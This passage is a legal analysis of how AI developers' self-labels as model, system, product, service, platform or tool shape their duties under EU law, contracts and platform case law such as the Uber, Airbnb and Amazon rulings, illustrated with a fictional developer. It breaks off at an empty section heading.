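# How AI Developers' Descriptions of Themselves as Model, Platform or Product Change Their Legal Duties

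## The labels and what depends on them

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) may call itself the maker of a model in a regulatory filing, a platform in its terms of service and the supplier of a tool in court. The choice of word matters because legislators and judges have attached different duties to different kinds of thing. The maker of a kettle, for example, has different duties to its customers than the operator of a website where strangers post. A company's self-classification is its own statement of what kind of thing it offers and what role it plays, whether in a contract, filing, notification or marketing. Anyone who wants to know what the company's legal duties are has to decide how much weight to give such statements.

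Several labels can fit one chatbot at once. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, put OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Hajdari noted in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) that it was the first AI chatbot the Commission had classified as a search engine. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission describes ChatGPT within two sentences as an AI system, a "hybrid service" and an "online search engine".

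### One chatbot under six labels

A chatbot is built around an AI model, which is a trained network. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no agreed boundary between a model and the components around it. The paper proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how a computer calculates with them. Under this definition, the standing instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation are not part of the model, and neither is a database that the chatbot consults while answering. EU law calls a model a general-purpose AI model if it can do many different tasks and other companies can build it into many applications.

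Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The chatbot that the public opens in a browser is therefore a system. According to *Recital 100* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, it is a general-purpose AI system if the model inside gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes. The similar term "general-purpose AI model" refers only to the model inside.

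Companies do not keep the model and the product apart in their own documents. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and moved to "system cards" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters that belong to the product around the model. In their view, selling a model as part of a larger product should not relieve a company of a model provider's duties.

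A chatbot can be seen as a product, a finished thing that a company designed and released. The natural question is then whether it was defective, and some laws make the maker of a defective product pay for harm even if nobody proves carelessness (strict product liability). The same chatbot can also be seen as a service, because the company runs the computers, changes the model and answers users' messages from day to day. The usual question about a service is whether the company took reasonable care.

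A platform is a place where other people supply the content. The Commission classified Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users spread "third-party content to the public". Platforms are one kind of intermediary, a service that carries, stores or finds what others supply. The law partly shields intermediaries from liability for that content. A chatbot that composes its own answers fits this description badly, though it fits better once users can publish their own bots on the company's site. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) finds that ChatGPT has both search-like functions and platform-like features, such as custom applications.

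Calling the chatbot a tool implies that the user, who chooses what to do with it, answers for the result. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people's responsibility for machines that fail in their hands is not absolute, and depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. The word "tool" therefore does not settle who answers for a chatbot failure that no user could have foreseen.

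| Label | Duties it tends to attract | Duties it tends to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Documenting the model for other firms; managing systemic risk if it is among the most capable | Duties that depend on one particular use, such as hiring |
| System | Duties that follow from the use, such as risk checks and notices to users | Duties about how another company trained the model inside |
| Product | Safe design, warnings, and payment for harm from defects | Few; the label mostly gives up defences open to services and platforms |
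| Service | Reasonable care, and whatever the contract promises | Strict liability for defects |
| Platform | Acting on illegal content; assessing risks once the audience is very large | Liability as the author or publisher of users' content |
| Tool | Clear instructions and honest statements of limits | Responsibility for results, which shifts towards the user |

The rows describe tendencies. Several can apply to one company at once, because a model is part of a system and a system can host other people's bots. "Product" and "service" are more often alternatives, since the outcome of a lawsuit over a particular harm may depend on which label the judge accepts.

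### Words for the supply chain

Upstream means nearer to the model's training, and downstream means nearer to its final use. Reed and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the developer, through firms that adapt the model, to the user, and finally to a recipient who feels the effects but had no part in producing them. The developer knows the model's limitations and known ways of failing but not how people will use it, while the user knows the use but may not know about the failures.

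Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the intermediate firms that adapt a model, but the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a deployer as whoever uses an AI system under its own authority for a non-personal purpose. It defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A firm that builds an application on a model is a "downstream provider". Since July 2026, downstream providers have been able to report a model's provider to the Commission for breaking the Act through a dedicated channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

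Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at medical notes. It changes the model because it changes the parameters, whereas rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions changes only the system. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) stress in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how anyone built it, and that the original builder need not know who is fine-tuning it or why. This is partly why it is hard to assign responsibility.

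A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model takes so many that people write the total in powers of ten; 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros. The legal measure is this total, whereas FLOPS, with a final S, usually means operations per second. Lawmakers like the total because it is easy to define and measure. Wang and colleagues warn that such technical properties are often poor proxies for the harm a model may do.

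An alignment failure is harmful model behaviour that the developer did not intend, such as flattering a user's delusions. In misuse, by contrast, a person wants the harmful result and the model supplies it. Reed and colleagues see no regulatory difficulty when an AI does what its user wanted and expected. They think difficulties arise when its actions were both undesired and unexpected.

### An invented developer

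Brindle AI and all the figures about it are fictional. It is a useful example because every label in the table fits some part of its business.

- Brindle trained one general-purpose AI model, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- It sells other companies access to that model.
- It runs a chatbot for the public. The chatbot's web search has 50 million monthly users in the EU.
- It hosts bots that its users make.
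- One customer, a hospital-software firm, fine-tunes Brindle's model with 10²¹ FLOP.

The hospital-software firm is downstream of Brindle. Its fine-tuning used one forty-thousandth of the computation that Brindle used for the original training, but even a small amount of training can change how a model behaves on a ward.

### Three ways a self-classification can have legal effect

A company's description of itself has legal force when a law refers to it. The law may require the company to classify itself, or it may treat the company's stated purpose as one of the facts to which it applies. If no provision does either, the description is only an argument. The authority looks at what the system does and gives the label only as much weight as the evidence supports. The common mistake is to give a line in the terms of service, such as "we are a platform", the force of a formal notification when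 nobody can name a provision that gives it that effect.

**The AI Act requires the company to classify itself.** The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its label for the most capable ones. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider whose model passes a threshold of training computation to notify the Commission within two weeks. Brindle's model is above the threshold. Brindle may argue in its notification that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model whose provider did not notify it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of such models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

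A company has more freedom to decide for itself whether its system is "high-risk". The Act lists sensitive uses that normally put a system in this category, but *Article 6* in the European Commission's edition lets a provider conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted this way. The provider must write down its assessment before release and, under the EU AI Act's *Article 49*, register itself and the system in an EU database. It must give the assessment to a national authority on request but does not need prior approval, so a wrong assessment can stand until someone checks it. The high-risk rules themselves will apply only from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those inside products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*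 (2026).

User counts are a form of self-classification, because the company decides what to count. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* that the DSA makes online search engines publish their EU audience every six months, and that 45 million monthly users make a service eligible for the strictest tier. OpenAI's help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, reports users of "ChatGPT search", meaning ChatGPT's search features, and the Commission then designated ChatGPT. Brindle's 50 million is also a count of people who use its web search, and it is above the 45 million threshold.

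**How a provider advertises an AI system can affect the system's legal class.** Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies, including in promotional and sales materials. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* lists intended purpose as the second thing to check, after whether the software is an AI system. If Brindle advertised its chatbot for ranking job applicants, the chatbot could move into a stricter class without any change to the software.

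How far a company can change its duties through careful wording varies from one provision to the next. Gowling WLG, a law firm, reads the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines as requiring a consistent purpose across all of a provider's materials, and as not allowing disclaimers or narrow descriptions to remove a system from the high-risk class. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps an exemption that depends on wording. When another firm turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to share documentation and known failure modes with that firm, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. The same amending law bans systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and a harmless stated purpose is not a defence by itself. The ban also covers a system whose design makes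 such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if it lacks adequate safeguards.

**A developer's legal duties depend on what its product does, whatever the developer calls it.** The European Commission says that "AI agent", a popular name for AI that carries out tasks by itself, is not a separate category under the AI Act, and that the existing definitions of system and general-purpose model cover agents. Brindle would therefore gain nothing by renaming its chatbot. It was harder to decide whether a chatbot is an "online search engine" under the DSA, because a chatbot writes an answer where a traditional search engine returns links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February for a functional reading of the term that would include chatbots. Six months later the Commission reached the same result, because ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the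 web".

Criminal courts can take the same approach. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers argued that explicit content was an inherent capability of the language model, which another company had built, and that their app merely exposed it. The court rejected this defence because the developers had modified the standing instructions, weakened the safety constraints, and designed the app in a way that drew users into explicit conversations.

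## Collecting what a developer says it is

The first step in deciding a developer's legal duties is to record how it describes itself, in its own words. A paraphrase can lose the difference between a "model" and a "service", which may decide a case. Companies also write each document for a particular reader, so a description means little without its date and audience.

### Which documents to collect

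Large developers keep an index of their contracts, which is the easiest place to start. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists separate terms for merchants' product feeds, financial services and a wallet feature, besides its usage policies. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has a similar index. Other documents take more searching. Each kind has its own purpose:

- Terms of use and business contracts divide the risk of loss between the company and its customers.
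- Usage policies limit what customers may do, and give the company grounds for cutting them off.
- Court filings are arguments for winning one case. A company may argue that its chatbot is not a product and also that, if it is one, it had no defect.
- Notifications to regulators give the facts that a statute requires, in the statute's own terms.
- Securities filings inform investors about the business, including legal risks that the company would leave out of an advertisement.
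- Marketing is there to sell, so it tends to describe the offering broadly.
- Submissions to lawmakers, such as a paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in 2022, argue for what the law should be.

Some developers also publish guidance on how their models should behave, which assigns roles to the developer, the business customer and the user. These roles concern whose instructions the model should follow and do not determine who pays when it causes harm.

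A record of each statement should include its exact words, the date they took effect, the offering they refer to and the company that made them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are an agreement with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and do not apply to people living in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, who have a separate contract, the *Europe Terms of Use*. The record should also show whether the document containing the statement is part of the contract. OpenAI's privacy policy, for example, is not part of its terms of use.

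Old versions are worth keeping because the relevant version is usually the one in force when the harm occurred. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) end with a changelog that goes back to 2021. According to the changelog, in November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications and began to rely on automated and manual monitoring. A statement about how closely OpenAI supervises its customers can therefore be accurate only for a particular period.

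Two people should each make the record independently. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, did this for the terms of six chatbots, using copies from 6 November 2025. Two readers worked through the same 59 questions for each chatbot, and a team member with experience of legal terms resolved the 86 differences between their records. In 57 of these, one reader had recorded something the other had not, and in the other 29 the two had recorded different things.

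### What the terms have in common

Pandit and colleagues summarise an early analysis of 13 generative AI services as they stood in early 2023. Six produced text, four produced images and three produced audio or video. They came from several countries, including the US, China and Russia. The analysis covered each service's terms and privacy policy, and in some cases its community guidelines.

Almost every service gave users ownership of the output, though many kept a broad licence to use it. Every service made the user liable if the output infringed someone's copyright. Most also had a takedown procedure, in which a rights holder reports infringing material and the company removes it. The procedure comes from US and EU law for companies that host other people's content, and following it helps those companies avoid liability.

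The researchers concluded that AI companies were presenting themselves as "neutral intermediaries" by treating output as if the user had supplied it and handling complaints as a host would. The researchers thought this was wrong, because a user supplies only a prompt and the model composes the answer. They have good evidence of what the terms contained, but their sample was small and their evidence of a common legal strategy is weaker. They themselves suspected that small companies had copied much of the wording from social media terms. Their view that AI models probably fell outside the DSA is out of date for ChatGPT, given the Commission's 2026 designation.

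As of November 2025, users were still solely responsible for the output under all six sets of terms that Pandit and colleagues read, and the companies gave no assurance of quality. None of the six clearly described the service's features. Someone looking for a label such as "model" or "platform" in such terms may find only a division of responsibility, and will have to look elsewhere for what the company thinks it is selling.

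Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied a much larger sample of 86 tools, drawn from a list of the most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of AI products, after exclusions. Their assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two people reviewed each set. The sample leaves out products whose customers rely mainly on private contracts, so the results offer little evidence about what large businesses negotiate.

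| Term | Tools out of 86 | Do US courts enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user must cover the provider's losses from certain claims (an indemnity) | 75 (87%) | Generally, though some state courts might refuse |
| Disputes go to a private arbitrator | 47 (55%) | Yes, with few exceptions |
| No class actions | 44 (51%) | Almost always when combined with arbitration |
| A cap or fixed sum for damages | 72 (84%) | Generally, if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to predict |
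| No warranties, or only limited ones | 84 (98%) | Generally |
| No claims for negligence | 73 (85%) | Generally, but the broadest versions are untested |
| One party may change the terms alone | 83 (97%) | Usually, though some judges refuse |

Only two of the 86 tools, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, came with a promise to cover the user if the output infringed copyright. Where the cap on damages was only a fixed sum, it ranged from $50 to $500. Arbitration clauses and class-action bans were less common than in online terms generally, where an earlier study found them in about two-thirds of contracts.

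### Which terms bind, and whom

US courts generally treat a click on "I agree" as acceptance of a contract, even though hardly anyone reads the terms. EU consumer law prohibits unfair terms, and Pandit and colleagues argue that the chatbot terms they read are potentially unfair. They say the terms give users responsibilities they cannot fulfil, because users have no information about how the model works and no control over it. This is an academic argument, and a court would have to examine each term. OpenAI's limits on its liability apply only as far as the law allows, so quoting its terms correctly may still overstate its protection.

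A contract binds the people who agreed to it. A regulator has not agreed to a chatbot's terms, so a class-action ban or a $100 liability cap in those terms cannot limit a fine. An injured outsider, such as someone the chatbot defames or whose work it copies, has not agreed to them either.

An indemnity can change who finally pays an outsider, but it does not remove the outsider's claim. Newman and Sawicki give the example of a jury that orders an AI company to pay $300,000 for ten infringing outputs. The company could then demand that amount from the user whose prompts produced the outputs. The copyright owner has still won against the company, and if the user cannot pay, the company bears the loss.

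The terms can still weaken the law in practice. Many US laws depend on private lawsuits, and Newman and Sawicki expect users to drop good claims when they must arbitrate alone for a small sum. Invalid terms can have a similar effect if users believe they are binding. A regulator who sees few lawsuits against a developer should therefore not assume that few people were harmed.

### How current contracts pass responsibility on

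OpenAI's consumer terms make users responsible for "Content", meaning both what they type and what they receive. Users must check whether output is accurate and suitable before they use or share it. They may not use output about a person to make decisions that legally or materially affect that person, such as medical or employment decisions. OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the last 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, if the limit is valid.

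OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations for an indemnity. According to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' contracts, Anthropic also asks individuals for one in its consumer terms, covering claims that arise from a breach or alleged breach of those terms. A private user can therefore face quite different risks with the two companies.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* made business customers responsible for everyone who reached OpenAI's services through their applications. Each customer was "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and had to cover third parties' claims related to its application. In return, OpenAI promised that the services would match their documentation and covered some intellectual property claims. According to ConductAtlas, a later version took effect on 1 January 2026, so anyone with a dispute after that date needs the newer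 text.

The 2025 agreement capped each side's liability at the customer's payments over 12 months, but the cap did not apply to indemnities. Suppose Brindle, the invented developer, used the same terms with the hospital-software firm, which had paid it €60,000 in the past year. A patient sues over the firm's application and wins €500,000 from Brindle. The patient signed nothing, so neither the cap nor the indemnity affects them. Brindle could claim the whole €500,000 from the firm if the indemnity was valid and covered the claim.

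Anthropic divides the risk with its business customers in a similar way. According to ConductAtlas's copy of the commercial terms, the customer covers claims about the data it supplies and about uses that break Anthropic's rules. In another ConductAtlas extract, Anthropic covers claims that a customer's authorised, paid use or the resulting output infringes intellectual property. Under Anthropic's *K12 Terms* for schools, the customer must also warn its users that factual statements in the output may be false.

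Usage policies add duties of supervision. OpenAI does not allow customers to automate high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, housing and credit without human review. A customer that offers others tailored advice that requires a licence must involve a licensed professional. Since 20 November 2026, a company that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models (a "model-access intermediary", in OpenAI's terms) has also needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists this requirement among the changes. Building a feature on a model does not by itself require approval.

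OpenAI explains this wording by attributing inaccurate output to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning" and describing responsible use as "a shared priority". It also says it wants to maximise users' control over how they use its tools. It restricts the use of output to train competing models partly because capabilities can pass to the new model without the safeguards.

Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note on the October 2025 revision, describes the changes as essentially an attempt to limit liability for output. Both accounts can be true, since a warning about errors informs users and helps the company in court. But a model's unpredictable errors explain only why a company will not guarantee the model's output, not why the user should bear the losses from those errors when the company chose the safeguards and can change them.

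### Comparing one company's descriptions

OpenAI describes its offerings differently depending on what it is selling and to whom. Advertisers accept its *Advertising Terms* (2026). Users who publish websites through ChatGPT accept the *ChatGPT Sites Terms*, and outside developers whose software runs inside ChatGPT accept the *Plugin Terms*. OpenAI's *Service Terms* include rules for GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build. An archived page from April 2026 shows how OpenAI markets its models to software developers.

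| Date | Document | OpenAI's words | Question that the words answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | *Services Agreement* | "Services", which customers build into "Customer Applications" | Who answers for a business customer's application? |
| 1 January 2026 | *Terms of Use* | "Services", including ChatGPT | Who bears a loss, OpenAI or the user? |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's page for developers | "OpenAI's platform" | What can a software developer build on? |
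| 15 October 2026 | *Advertising Terms* | "Advertising Services" | What is an advertiser buying? |
| 20 November 2026 | *Usage policies* | "tools", "products", "services" and "systems" | What may people use OpenAI's technology for? |
| Undated | *Service Terms* | "your GPT" | Who answers for a bot that a user builds? |
| Undated | *ChatGPT Sites Terms* | "your ChatGPT Site" | Who answers for a website that a user publishes? |
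| Undated | *Plugin Terms* | "your App within the Services" | On what conditions can outside software run in ChatGPT? |

Two descriptions conflict if they concern the same offering at the same time, bear on the same legal question and cannot both be true. Most of the descriptions in the table do not conflict in this sense. "Platform" on the page for developers means software that others can build on, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI is a platform in the DSA's sense. The terms for GPTs and websites are better evidence because they concern material that users supply. But they cover only those parts of the business, and a court could learn little from them about an ordinary answer from ChatGPT.

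The labels "product" and "service" come closer to conflicting. OpenAI has argued in court that ChatGPT is a software-based service, while its usage policies include the sentence "We build AI products". That sentence would be weak evidence against OpenAI, because businesses use "product" for almost anything they sell and the same policies also refer to services. A judge would learn more from how OpenAI designs, releases and updates ChatGPT.

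A promise sometimes appears to conflict with the contract because readers misunderstand whom it covers. OpenAI received favourable headlines in 2023 for "Copyright Shield", a promise to pay customers' costs in copyright cases. Newman and Sawicki point out that it covered only enterprise customers and those who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), not ordinary ChatGPT users.

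Marketing is worth collecting even if the contract excludes it, because a regulator investigating misleading advertising or an AI system's intended purpose is not a party to the contract and so is not bound by the exclusion. About two-thirds of the terms in Newman and Sawicki's sample contained a clause that cancels earlier promises and statements, and US courts generally enforce such clauses between the parties.

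Differences between figures need the same test as differences between words. Brindle reports 50 million monthly EU users of its web search. If its brochure for advertisers gave 70 million for the chatbot, both figures could be right, since 20 million people might chat without starting a search. If the brochure gave 70 million for the web search over the same months, at least one figure would be wrong, but either would put Brindle above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. If Brindle had reported 40 million to the public and 70 million to advertisers, its legal tier would depend on which figure was right, and the Commission would need to see how Brindle had counted.

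## How courts tested companies that said they were only platforms

The next step after recording what a company calls itself is to compare that label with what the company does. Courts did this before chatbots existed, when taxi apps, holiday-letting sites and online shops said they were platforms and that other people supplied the rides, rooms and goods. Each judgment interprets a particular law, so none of them settles what a chatbot is. But anyone can check an AI company for the kinds of facts the judges looked for.

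### Why companies like the word "platform"

*The Politics of 'Platforms'* (2010), by the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, examines how companies use the word "platform", with YouTube as the main example. The word can mean software that other programs run on, a raised structure, a basis for opportunity or a set of political positions. Gillespie argued that companies benefit from mixing these meanings. They can present themselves to users as an open place to speak, to advertisers as a way to reach an audience, and to lawmakers as merely a neutral structure. The word draws attention away from the companies' choices about what to promote, what to remove and where to place advertisements.

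Courts have reason to check a label that is convenient for the company using it, but the convenience cannot decide a case, because the label may also be accurate. The EU's highest court accepted Airbnb's claim that it was only a platform but rejected a nearly identical claim from Uber.

### Uber and the taxi licence

In 2014 a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber for unfair competition. Uber's app connected passengers with non-professional drivers who used their own cars, and neither Uber nor the drivers had the licences that the city's taxi rules required. According to Durri, a labour-law researcher, Uber argued that its app was only a technical platform and therefore an "information society service". EU law uses this term for services normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the customer's request, and it limits how far member states can restrict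 them. The Spanish judge thought that if Uber was right, its practices could not count as unfair.

In the European Court of Justice's *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the judges accepted part of this argument. Putting a driver in touch with a passenger is, in principle, a separate service from driving. But they found that Uber did much more:

- Uber selected the drivers, who would not have offered rides without the app.
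- It set at least the maximum fare.
- It took the passenger's money and then paid part of it to the driver.
- It had some control over the quality of the cars and the drivers' conduct, and could exclude drivers.

The court concluded that Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the drivers' service. The app was an integral part of a larger service whose main component was transport. Uber therefore lost the protection that EU law gives to online services, and each member state could regulate it. The case then went back to the Spanish court, which still had to decide the unfair competition claim.

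### Airbnb and the estate agent's licence

A French tourism association complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the professional licence that France's Hoguet Law requires. The complaint led to criminal proceedings. *C-390/18* (Van Acker, 2020) explains that the association also argued that Airbnb's site was an integral part of an overall accommodation service, the same reasoning on which Uber had lost.

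This time the court accepted the company's claim to be only a platform. The press release *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019) gives the court's reasons. Airbnb mainly provided a tool for presenting and finding places to rent. Hosts and guests had other ways to find each other, some of them long-standing. The court found no evidence in the file that Airbnb set or capped rents, and it found no decisive influence over the choice of hosts or homes.

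Airbnb also handled payments, offered hosts insurance and gave them a tool for estimating a rent. The court treated all of these as extras. Uber handled payments too, but the cases differed in control over the price, the selection of suppliers and whether the underlying service would exist without the company. A host could ignore Airbnb's estimate, but an Uber driver could not charge more than the maximum fare. The finding depended on the evidence, so a court might decide differently about a letting site that penalised hosts for ignoring its suggested rents.

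Airbnb won the argument about its label, which decided which rules applied but did not by itself free the company from the licence. EU law allows a member state to restrict an online service from another member state if it meets certain conditions, including notifying the European Commission first. France had not notified the Commission, so it could not enforce the Hoguet Law against Airbnb. Van Acker points out that nobody had asked the EU court whether Airbnb was an estate agent under French law.

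### Uber's drivers and the wording of a contract

Uber's British drivers claimed the minimum wage and paid leave, which UK law gives "workers" but not people in business for themselves. Uber replied that the drivers were independent contractors and that its London company was only their booking agent. The contracts supported Uber. The passengers' terms included the sentence "Uber UK does not itself provide transportation services", and in the drivers' agreement Uber denied that it directed or controlled them.

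The UK Supreme Court ruled against Uber in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), holding that its drivers were workers. The court refused to treat the written agreement even as the starting point for deciding this. Parliament had passed the laws protecting workers because employers can often dictate the terms of a contract. If the employer's wording decided who was a worker, the employer could choose whether those laws applied to it. The laws also void any clause meant to exclude their protection.

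The judges relied on five facts about how Uber ran the service:

- Uber set the fares, and so decided what drivers earned.
- It imposed the contract terms.
- It limited drivers' freedom to refuse rides. Drivers who accepted fewer than 80% of requests received warnings, and the app could eventually log them off for ten minutes.
- It controlled how drivers worked, partly through ratings. A driver with at least 200 trips whose average stayed below 4.4 out of 5 could lose the account.
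- It prevented drivers and passengers from exchanging contact details, so drivers could not build up their own customers.

Drivers were free to choose when and where to work, but that did not outweigh Uber's control over them while they were working.

AI companies could easily repeat two of Uber's arguments. Uber said that penalising drivers for refusing trips was good for passengers. The court did not doubt this, but said that a sensible commercial reason for control does not make it any less a form of control. Uber also said that the licensing rules required some of its controls, and the court gave this no weight. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that filters its model's answers because a regulator requires it could not ask a judge to ignore the filtering.

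The judgment also helps identify documents that do not match the business. A document that nobody uses for its apparent purpose is weak evidence of what the business is. Uber's software, for example, produced an "invoice" from the driver to the passenger after each trip, but the passenger never received it. The drivers' agreement was addressed to "an independent company", although the vast majority of drivers had signed up as individuals.

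A company's wording can count for more under other laws. In *Secret Hotels2* (2014), an earlier case about value added tax, the same court started from the contracts of a company that marketed hotel rooms, checked whether they matched the economic reality, and accepted that the company was an agent for the hotels. In Aslam, the court attributed the difference to the purpose of each law. Tax law generally leaves businesses free to organise their transactions as they choose, while employment law exists partly because workers cannot negotiate. Anyone who wants to set aside a developer's contract should therefore be able to explain why the law in question does not leave the matter to the contract.

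### The EU's presumption of employment

The EU has since adopted a similar rule for people who find work through apps. The Platform Work Directive (European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) requires authorities to look mainly at how the work is done, "irrespective of how the relationship is designated" in a contract. If the facts indicate direction and control, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The presumption applies in tax, criminal and social security proceedings only if a member state chooses to extend it to them.

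The directive covers companies that organise people's work and use automated systems to monitor those workers or make decisions about them. It excludes services whose primary purpose is sharing assets, so a site for letting homes would normally fall outside it. Calling itself a platform does not help a company avoid the directive's duties, because those duties apply to "digital labour platforms".

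The final Platform Work Directive is weaker than the original plan. According to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the platform work directive* (2025), every earlier draft contained an EU-wide presumption of employment, but the adopted version makes each member state create its own, based on its own concept of employment. The same delivery company could therefore be an employer in one country and not in another.

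Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive.

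Other countries are further behind. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft by 1 December in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. A directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until national law includes them. A courier suing a delivery company in Germany therefore cannot yet rely on the new presumption, though German courts may still find an employment relationship under existing law.

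Companies can also distance themselves from the work by subcontracting it. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their workers directly. The directive does not go that far, but it requires member states to give workers hired through an intermediary the same level of protection as those hired directly.

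### Amazon as a seller or a marketplace

Amazon sells its own goods on its website alongside goods from outside sellers. When an outside seller's product injured someone, Amazon argued in US courts that it had only provided the marketplace, and that strict product liability applies to those who make or sell the product.

The plaintiff in *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019) lost the sight in one eye when a dog collar broke and the leash sprang back at her. Nobody could find the collar's seller, which called itself The Furry Gang. A federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that Amazon counted as a seller under Pennsylvania law. The majority found that the victim could not claim from anyone else, that liability would encourage safety, that Amazon was better placed than the customer to keep dangerous goods out of circulation, and that it could spread the cost.

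The *Oberdorf* ruling is not a precedent, although the four questions are still a useful way to think about the problem. The full appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, then asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court what state law required. The parties settled before that court answered.

*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) is a stronger precedent, though only in California. A replacement laptop battery had exploded and burned the customer. Amazon had stored the battery in its warehouse, taken the payment and shipped the battery in Amazon packaging. A state appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, whether it was called a retailer, a distributor or a facilitator.

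The Supreme Court of Texas reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), after a small child swallowed a battery from a remote control. As in *Bolger*, Amazon had stored and shipped the product. But the court read Texas law as reserving this liability for companies that had at some point transferred ownership of the product, and Amazon had never owned it.

In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that, under federal law, Amazon was the "distributor" of more than 400,000 items that outside sellers had sold through its warehouses. They included faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electric shock, and children's sleepwear that broke the flammability rules. Amazon said it was a logistics provider, which the law exempts, but the exemption covers only companies that solely receive, hold or transport goods. The commission found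 that Amazon did more than that, and in January 2025 it ordered the company to notify buyers and offer refunds. Amazon challenged the order in court two months later.

When a company claims an exemption, it matters whether the exemption contains the word "solely". An exemption for those who solely store and transport goods does not cover a company that also runs the shop that sells them.

### Russmedia and the false advertisement

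Russmedia ran a Romanian classified ads website. In 2018 an unknown person posted an ad that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a higher court reversed the award because it considered Russmedia merely a host.

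The EU Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia in December 2025, holding that the company was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, jointly with the person who had posted it. A controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The judges relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, in which it reserved the right to copy, distribute, change and delete users' advertisements for its own purposes. They also noted that the site let people advertise anonymously.

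A website in Russmedia's position must look for advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, before it publishes them. It must check that the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the website must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. The EU's liability protection for hosts did not excuse Russmedia from these duties, so a company can be a host under one law and a controller under another for the same advertisement.

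This case gives developers reason to review their own contracts. A court can treat a broad licence over users' material as evidence that the company uses the material for its own ends, even if the company meant the licence only as a precaution.

### The case for the companies

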